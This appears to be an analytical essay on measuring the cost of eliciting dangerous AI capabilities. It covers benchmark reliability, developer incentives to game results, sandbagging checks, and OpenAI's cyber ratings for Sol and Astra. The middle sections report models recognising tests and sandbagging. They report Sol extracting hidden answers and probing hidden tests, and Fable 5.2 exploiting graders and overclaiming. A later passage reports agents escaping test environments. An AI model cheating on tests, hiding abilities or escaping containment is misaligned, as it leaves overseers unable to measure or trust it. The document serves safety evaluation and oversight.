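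Two harnesses may not be enough. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of model and harness combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few harnesses.

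In the example above, getting 33 successes in each of the four cells would cost $66,000. The developer would already have spent half of that on the old model in the old harness, and rerunning the old model in the new harness would add $16,500. Tests are much cheaper when models succeed often. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a total of $40,000 for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run.

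Labor adds to these costs. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. Outside testers may also lose access to old models. Shi and colleagues left Gemini 3 Pro out of one analysis because Google had deprecated it. A developer that keeps the weights of its own models can avoid this problem.

### Leaked tasks, solved-out suites and token prices

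A well-controlled comparison can still mislead if newer models saw the tasks or their solutions during training. To check for this, Shi and colleagues compared each model's success rates on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Without a spending cap, Opus 4.5 completed 34.2% of the older tasks and 34.8% of the newer ones, while GPT-5.2 completed 21.7% and 13.0%. GPT-5.2's gap was not statistically significant, but a real gap of that size would make each success on the older tasks about 40% cheaper, so the check does not rule out a meaningful effect.

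Agents with internet access may also find answers during a test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked the site hosting the solutions. Cursor, which makes coding tools, estimated that such leaks inflated scores on another benchmark by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. If newer models are better at finding leaked answers, elicitation costs will seem to fall faster than they really do.

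Costs can still distinguish between models when they solve nearly every task in a suite, as on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. But testers eventually need harder tasks, and they can link the old and new suites by running at least one model on both.

Correcting a faulty suite can also create a false trend. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's original 731 tasks. No model had solved one of these tasks until the researchers added a missing requirement to its instructions, and then all five systems they examined solved it. Testers who compared new results with old ones would see the cost of that task drop from unmeasurable to modest, entirely because of the repair.

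Token counts avoid the problem of changing prices, but testers still need to decide which tokens to count. An agent usually rereads its history at every step. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, after 100 steps the agent will have added 100,000 tokens of text but read about 5 million. A better model that finishes in 50 steps would add half as much text but read a quarter as much. The measured cost would fall twofold or fourfold, depending on which tokens testers count. In its 2024 study, METR counted what agents read as well as what they wrote, whereas McFadyen and colleagues measured efficiency in output tokens.

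### When elicitation can bound risk

Even a careful measurement gives only the testers' cost, and an attacker's might be lower. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what a developer must show before treating test results as a limit on what could go wrong. It separates the danger from people who misuse the model from the danger that the model behaves differently outside the test.

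In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for attackers, and the developer has to argue that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers it is worried about. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. To apply this argument to elicitation cost, a developer would have to show that no realistic attacker could succeed for less than the testers spent.

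Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that real use will bring out an ability that the tests missed. A developer can prompt a version of the model trained to help with any request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. A developer who fine-tunes must show that whatever holds the model back in the test would also appear during training, and that training would remove it.

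Redwood Research worries that a model could underperform for ordinary reasons as well as deliberately. The developer may have too few examples of the task for fine-tuning to work, or the examples may teach the model to imitate people when a different approach would suit it better. In one set of research tasks, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

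These arguments work best when the deployed model and its environment do not change. No team of testers can try everything that the entire machine learning research community may later invent. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which is another reason to rerun old models. The developer can respond to what it finds only while the model remains secure on its own servers.

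A trend is reliable only if the gap between what testers pay and the lowest possible cost also stays about the same. Suppose the lowest possible cost falls from $1,000 with an old model to $500 with its successor. If testers pay twice the minimum with the old model but four times the minimum with the new one, because they have not yet learned to use it well, they will measure $2,000 both times and report no change.

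## How could a developer or a model distort the measure?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people benefit from changing its value. If a fall in elicitation cost required a developer to delay a release or build stronger safeguards, the developer would have an incentive to keep the measured cost high. A model could also keep the measured cost high by performing below its ability when it recognizes a test.

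### How a developer could make elicitation look expensive

| What the developer does | Why the measured cost stays high | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little on elicitation | Weak prompts and tools produce few successes | Total spending, staff hours and the techniques tried |
| Stops attempts early | Some attempts end just before they would have succeeded | Success rates at several token budgets |
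| Chooses hard tasks | Newer models face tasks that older ones never attempted | The full task list, and the old model's results on it |
| Tests with safeguards on | Refusals and blocked answers count as failures | The version tested and the number of refusals |
| Quotes list prices | An attacker may be able to pay less | Token counts, separate from prices |
| Trains against the test | The model fails the known tasks but keeps the ability | Results on similar tasks that the developer has never seen |

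A developer that spends little can truthfully report that its testers failed, but it can't support a claim that the task is expensive. Under the rule for unsolved tasks, testers would have to spend about $300,000 and still fail before the developer could say that a task probably costs at least $100,000. They could still waste that money on a poor harness, so an outsider needs to know the methods as well as the budget.

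Safeguards can lower a score even on harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic disclosed this gap in a footnote.

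Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models notes which model each test used. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. An outsider would therefore need a count of refusals and blocked answers as well as the model's name.

List prices can differ even for a single model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in an optional fast mode. The system card for the 5.1 models reports that they matched or beat Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the saving came from using fewer tokens.

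Hiding a trend is harder than inflating a single result, because the distortion has to grow with each generation. If the true elicitation cost falls fivefold per generation, a developer that wants to report no change must overstate it fivefold for the first new model, 25-fold for the second and 125-fold for the third. An outsider who ran the old and new models with the same methods would probably notice.

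### Deliberate gaming and ordinary under-elicitation

A developer may get a weak test result because it wants reassurance or because it lacks time, staff or good methods. Anthropic's early tests seem to fit the second explanation. The company had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team later clarified in an online discussion that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of missing a crossing was low.

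That argument gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on an estimate of distance that comes from elicitation. If a developer misses the five- to twentyfold gain that AISI attributes to good elicitation, the error could use up most or all of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, reports that companies generally don't test versions trained specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. As a result, they underestimate how capable someone could make the model. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and the author found limited public evidence that it was following through. One published example of such a test is OpenAI's training of gpt-oss for biology and hacking.

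A commenter on the post, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled that everyone had agreed it would eventually include fine-tuning. Almost three years later, fine-tuning still wasn't the norm. This sounds more like neglect than a plan to hide something, and developers have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a model trained to design weapons would be dangerous if someone stole it.

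Outsiders can compare the effort a developer puts into different tests, even though they can't infer its intentions from an elicitation cost figure. If a developer uses its best harness and longest reasoning on the benchmarks it advertises, but a basic setup on tests of dangerous abilities, it should have to explain the difference.

### Reasons to downplay or exaggerate danger

A finding of danger can be very expensive for a developer. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos. The reported reason was that Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small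 group of partners at the government's request. A developer that expects such restrictions has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities.

Companies that sell security tools have the opposite incentive. The same newsletter mentions that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced a tool with hacking abilities equal to those of Mythos. Developers may also want to impress investors, and safety researchers may get more attention for alarming results.

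A company could exaggerate a fall in cost without using false numbers by quoting the cost of one successful attempt and leaving out the failures. On Irregular's longer hacking challenge, this would reduce the reported cost per success from $965 to $7.15. An outsider would need the number of attempts to catch this, as they would to check a figure that looks too high. Repeated exaggeration would also make developers less likely to act on a real fall in cost.

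### How often models recognize tests

A model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, on its own or because its developer designed it to. To sandbag only on dangerous-capability tests, a model has to recognize them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it does not by itself mean that a model is sandbagging.

Models seldom say that they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions about honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that leading models extremely rarely mention being tested, but considered it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without revealing this in their reasoning.

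A model may mention being tested less often even as it gets better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

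*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In every family of closed models, the newer release scored higher than the older one.

Anthropic also looks for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results from the company's behavioral audits. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5, 35% from Mythos 5.1 and 32% from Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior, so readers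 can't correct for it.

### Whether recognition changes what models do

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study that found recognizing a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. But it reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

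One of Anthropic's newest models seems to behave differently when explicitly told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models an exercise containing a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Adding one line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

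Across peralice's full benchmark of such exercises, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. It appeared to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. We would expect this pattern from Goodhart's law, with better scores on recognizable tests and little change elsewhere. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

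These experiments concern cheating, and there is much less evidence that leading models hide dangerous abilities. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, an automated review of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests flagged 20 for people to read, one of which showed possible sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, although the company rated the model among its most capable at completing covert side tasks without detection. A model might also resist training meant to bring out an ability, which would weaken one of the most powerful methods of elicitation.

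### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a capability almost impossible to measure even when the model isn't hiding anything. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

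| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's outside judgment therefore relied in part on the developer's own tests.

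Elicitation cost also depends on how testers count attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose 100 attempts cost $10 each, and the model solves the task without cheating in 10 of them and cheats in 30. The cost per success is $100 if cheating counts as failure, $25 if it counts as success and $70 if testers discard those attempts along with their cost. If the next model cheats more, a developer could report a rise or a fall in cost by changing how it counts cheating.

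Counting all cheating as failure in hacking tests may understate the danger, since breaking into the test environment is itself a hacking skill. But a shortcut that exists only because the testers made a mistake won't work against a real target. Testers should publish the elicitation cost under each scoring rule and describe the shortcuts, so that readers can judge which ones would work elsewhere.

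METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect it. A later model that misbehaved much less would worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### When measured cost rises as ability grows

If a model holds back in a share h of its test attempts, and those attempts cost as much as the others, the measured cost per success is

measured cost = true cost / (1 − h)

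Here is what would happen if the true cost fell by 60% with each generation while models held back more often:

| | True cost per success | Attempts in which the model holds back | Measured cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $1,000 | 0% | $1,000 |
| Second model | $400 | 60% | $1,000 |
| Third model | $160 | 90% | $1,600 |

The developer would see no change in measured cost and then an increase, and might decide that its next model needed no extra protection. If the third model did not hold back in real use, an attacker would pay $160. No published data show this, and the shares in the example are far higher than the one possible case in 1,000 transcripts. But even modest sandbagging could hide a small fall in cost. A 30% decline would not appear in the measurements if the newer model held back in 30% of attempts.

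A developer could check whether a model is holding back by also tracking elicitation cost on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If elicitation cost keeps falling for repairing complicated software but suddenly rises for exploiting it, the model may be holding back on exploitation. Refusals or a change in the harness could cause the same pattern, so the developer would have to rule those out.

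### Checks for sandbagging

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more direct check, giving a model clearly harmless questions, sometimes with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back, because the questions are the same. Testers could also compare cost per success with and without the note. The check would miss a model that recognizes dangerous questions without a label, or one that ignores the label because the questions are obviously harmless.

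*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right. A score of 10 would suggest that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The method did not work on small models told to underperform, because they favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. It also wouldn't help with most hacking tasks, where guessing almost never succeeds and no score can be noticeably below chance.

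Testers can also practice on models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and the others to serve as decoys, which kept their abilities but were meant to confuse the investigators. A second team then had to identify the underperforming models, and at a later stage it could use further training to do so. A developer could run its whole elicitation procedure on such models and see whether it recovered the true elicitation cost. Failure would be a clear warning about the procedure, but success would be less conclusive, because a model that learned to hold back on its own might do it differently from one trained to do so.

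### What outside testers can check

Publishing budgets and methods would expose the simplest forms of gaming, but readers would still have to trust that the developer had reported every run. Held-out tasks make it harder to train against a test as long as the developer hasn't seen them, but the public can't check their difficulty while they remain secret. Both remedies work better if an independent tester runs some of the attempts.

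Outside testers need a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to use it well. METR had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to its raw reasoning. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5, and AISI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time could themselves overestimate the elicitation cost.

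Evaluators' independence is also limited. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

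### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has since begun to let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models), and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organization will send six people for four months.

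Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives its staff six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. An assessor could use such transcripts to check elicitation costs by counting the failures, refusals and tokens directly.

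OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's further requests for access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

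OpenAI's embedded evaluator program isn't designed to check elicitation costs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. The part of the program closest to such a check is METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments on versions of the model saved during training, but it is looking for misaligned behavior rather than measuring the cost of eliciting dangerous capabilities.

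Embedded assessors could still measure elicitation costs before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. However, Transluce's current terms don't allow it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that the elicitation cost of a dangerous ability had fallen sharply in one of these models, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but not the public.

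## How would a cost-based warning work, and would it have come in time?

Suppose a developer released its last three models four months apart, and they cost $10,000, $4,000 and $1,600 per success at a dangerous task. The cost fell 2.5-fold with each release. The developer is worried about attackers with $100 to spend, so it wants to know when the cost will fall another 16-fold, to $100. At the same rate, this takes log 16 / log 2.5 = 3.03 releases, or about 12 months.

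If safeguards take six months to prepare, work on them has to begin while the trend is still six months from the $100 line. Six months is one and a half release intervals, so the alarm belongs at $100 × 2.5^1.5, or about $395. In general,

alarm = danger line × r^(L / T)

where r is the fall per release, L is the number of months needed to prepare and T is the number of months between releases. The result depends heavily on r:

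| Fall in cost per release | Time until the cost reaches $100 | Alarm for six months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 19 months | $240 |
| 2.5-fold | 12 months | $395 |
| 4-fold | 8 months | $800 |

The formula assumes that the cost falls smoothly, but a developer sees a new figure only when a new model arrives. If the cost falls 2.5-fold per release, the next three models would cost $640, $256 and $102 per success. An alarm set at $395 would not go off until the $256 model, when the danger line would be only four months away. Adding one release interval to the preparation time fixes this. Planning for ten months' notice raises the alarm threshold to about $990, so the $640 model would set it off eight months before the danger line.

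The alarm can fail to give any warning if elicitation costs start falling faster. If the drop sped up to 4-fold per model, elicitation would cost $400 on the next model and $100 on the one after. The first would be just above the $395 alarm threshold, and the second would already be at the danger line.

The developer also can't know r exactly. With ten successes each on the first and third models, the standard error formula for comparing costs gives a 95% range for r of about 1.6-fold to 3.9-fold per release. At those rates, the cost could reach $100 in 8 to 23 months. Collecting the 20 successes would cost $116,000. A cautious developer would plan for the fast end of the range and set the alarm at about $3,000, which includes the extra release interval. The third model's cost of $1,600 is below that threshold, so the model would have triggered the alarm on arrival.

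The danger line is also a guess, because it depends on how much attackers are assumed to be able to spend. Raising that budget from $100 to $1,000 brings the expected date forward by ten months, so assumptions about who the attackers are can affect the forecast as much as the measurements do.

### When cost comes before the threshold

Cost can give early warning of a threshold that concerns cheap or reliable use, because a model usually succeeds rarely and expensively before it reaches such a threshold. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity is partly of this kind, since it concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI lists consistency among three skills that severe attacks have required. It says that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with attacks on that scale. A model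 that succeeds in 5% of attempts and one that succeeds in 20% would both fall short of this standard. But if their attempts cost the same, the second model costs a quarter as much per success, and a developer that tracked cost would see the threshold getting closer.

The Critical level depends on whether a model can do something at all, so a model that built the required exploits for a million dollars each would still meet OpenAI's definition. Until the first success, the developer knows only a lower bound on the cost. That success may itself be the evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case the cost estimate would come too late to serve as a warning.

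This problem has already arisen at the High level. Irregular runs a set of long, multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of each model, neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex completed any of them, although GPT-5.3-Codex often made partial progress, such as finding a plausible way in. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and was taking a precautionary approach. A cost series based on these scenarios would have contained no successes when OpenAI made that decision.

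Testers can sometimes get a finite cost earlier by giving the model a hint, counting partial progress or fine-tuning it on the task. ExploitBench gives the model a description of a known flaw and awards credit for intermediate stages. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning this way in their forecasts, though not for hacking.

A hint can also remove the hardest part of the task. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol look for unknown flaws in widely used software, the main difficulty was judgment in developing exploits, including deciding which leads deserved a large investment. Telling the model which flaw to work on removes much of that difficulty. The cost with the hint could fall to a few dollars while the model still couldn't do the task unaided. Testers would therefore need to measure the cost with progressively smaller hints and see how quickly each version became affordable.

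### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra is a real case for testing a cost-based warning. In July 2026, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model failed to build a working exploit of critical severity for any of the hardened programs it attacked in their standard configurations. The system card came out on July 9. On August 7, 29 days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the level for Astra. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. It designated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

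To be rated Critical, a model must either build, without human help, working exploits of every severity for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from tests on a browser and an operating system. Astra received the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to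 full control within 12 hours.

The benchmark results pointed the same way but were less conclusive. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it instead. On a new internal test with 22 targets, 21 of which contained previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one.

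Outside testers also saw a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened systems, so the case for the rating depends mostly on the company's own two expert-led tests. Irregular may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI did, and may have given Astra less time and fewer subagents.

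OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in August. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the model's weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and on August 18 it wrote that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still paused. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the jobs being monitored. A developer that responds to a false alarm in this way could face similar delays and computing overhead for months.

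When it released Astra, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk, and added a monitor that can stop a task if the model appears to be acting without authorization.

OpenAI had 27 days between its public warning and the release. That was enough partly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. But its framework also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and Astra already existed when the warning came. A warning in time for those safeguards would have had to come from tests of Sol or an earlier model.

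### What the published costs would have shown

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, includes dollar figures from Irregular. At GPT-5's prices, the average cost per success on challenges the model solved was $3.70 for simulated network attacks, $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, and $12.90 for avoiding detection. Irregular's own reports on the later models give either a comparison with the previous model or no cost at all:

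| Model | Irregular's cost per success | Multi-stage scenarios completed | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3.70 to $12.90, on short challenges | None, for GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not given | None | High |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | Some | High |
| GPT-5.5 | Lower than GPT-5.4's, on scenarios | More than GPT-5.4 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher | 7 of 11 | High |
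| GPT-6 Astra | About a third of Sol's | 9 of 10 | Critical |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides the first sign of a falling cost but does not give the size of the fall. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* then found that a success with Sol cost about the same as with GPT-5.5 or slightly more. A developer that used this comparison in the trigger formula in July would have gotten an r of about 1 and forecast no further fall. Within a month, OpenAI had a model for which it could not rule out the Critical level, and Irregular later estimated that this model's successes cost a third as much as Sol's.

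The level of the cost would not have helped either. GPT-5.2 could already solve the short challenges for $13 or less per success, which is within almost any attacker's budget, yet OpenAI judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching even High. An alarm based on these challenges would have gone off too early to be informative about Critical, while one based on complete attacks against hardened software would have had no successes from which to calculate a cost until Astra. Useful tasks would be harder than the short challenges but easier than complete attacks. FrontierCyber is the nearest candidate, but it was Irregular's newest set in July, so there were no earlier results from which to calculate a trend.

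Irregular's test conditions also varied across models and reports. GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, while the GPT-5.2 models it was compared with ran in Irregular's own. The set of tasks changed too. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in the first report and 34 of 226 in the second, so the same model's score rose from 10% to 15%.

The threefold fall from Sol to Astra assumes the same price per token for both models, so it reflects a change in ability. An attacker's actual saving would also depend on Astra's price, which Android Central gives as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The number of tokens needed also fell sharply on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. Sol therefore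 used almost six times as many output tokens per solved task. But OpenAI could measure this fall only after it had Astra, which was too late to forecast it.

Some measurements from July did point toward Astra. OpenAI found that Sol used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 to identify promising leads and dead ends. Sol also gained partial control of a program through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. SecurityWeek reported that Sol matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with roughly a third of the output tokens, although token counts are a weak basis for comparing models from different developers. A developer that had agreed in advance to act on partial progress could have raised the alarm in July, only about a month before the announcement on August 7.

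There were also warnings outside the tests. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the most serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face. Even so, a developer whose current agents are escaping their test environments has good reason to secure its next model without waiting for a cost trend.

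The public data can't show whether a better series would have worked. OpenAI could have measured the cost of the same intermediate tasks on several versions of Astra during training, and the threefold fall might have appeared gradually. But Irregular's last comparison before August, between Sol and GPT-5.5, would have reassured a developer just before the largest reported improvement.

### Why token cost matters less in biology

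Anthropic faced a similar decision about biology when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards the following month as its models approached the High level for biology. In December, OpenAI was still treating GPT-5.2 as High without definitive evidence, and described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help.

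A cost series would have added little to these decisions. An answer to a virology question costs very little even with an expensive model. The larger obstacles are laboratory skill, materials and time, and a cheaper answer removes none of them. OpenAI notes in Sol's system card that errors compound across the steps of an experiment, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. Suppose a novice attempts a five-step procedure, with an 80% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the other. The whole procedure then works about 4% of the time (0.8^4 × 0.1). Cutting the price of the model's advice tenfold would not change that figure, but advice that raised the weak step to 50% would make success five times as likely.

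Human trials measure this kind of help more directly. Researchers give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how many complete a safe laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. They could then calculate a cost per success in hours and materials instead of tokens. But repeating the trial for every model would be slow and expensive. To detect that the cost has halved, researchers would need roughly 33 successes with each model. If 10% of novices succeed with the old model and 20% with the new one, that would take about 500 people.

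OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology rely on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all scored about 0.53, below the 0.60 that OpenAI treats as a sign of possible Critical capability. In another, which concerns a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, where the preliminary mark is also 0.60. Both tests measure predictive accuracy, so they have no natural cost per success. A developer also can't use hacking costs to track biology, since the model that cut the cost of hacking to about a third did no better than its predecessor on the first test.

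OpenAI has started preparing for the Critical level in biology anyway. It is developing four threat scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify the main bottlenecks and the tests that could monitor them. A developer can begin this work as soon as it expects to need the safeguards eventually, which is reasonable where no good cost measure exists.

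### Benchmark scores, time horizons and fixed intervals

Ordinary benchmark scores gave OpenAI useful notice that its models were approaching the High level in cybersecurity. In November 2025, its Safety Advisory Group judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. On December 10, OpenAI warned that upcoming models would probably reach High, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. OpenAI cited scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by hacking. Eight weeks after the warning, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

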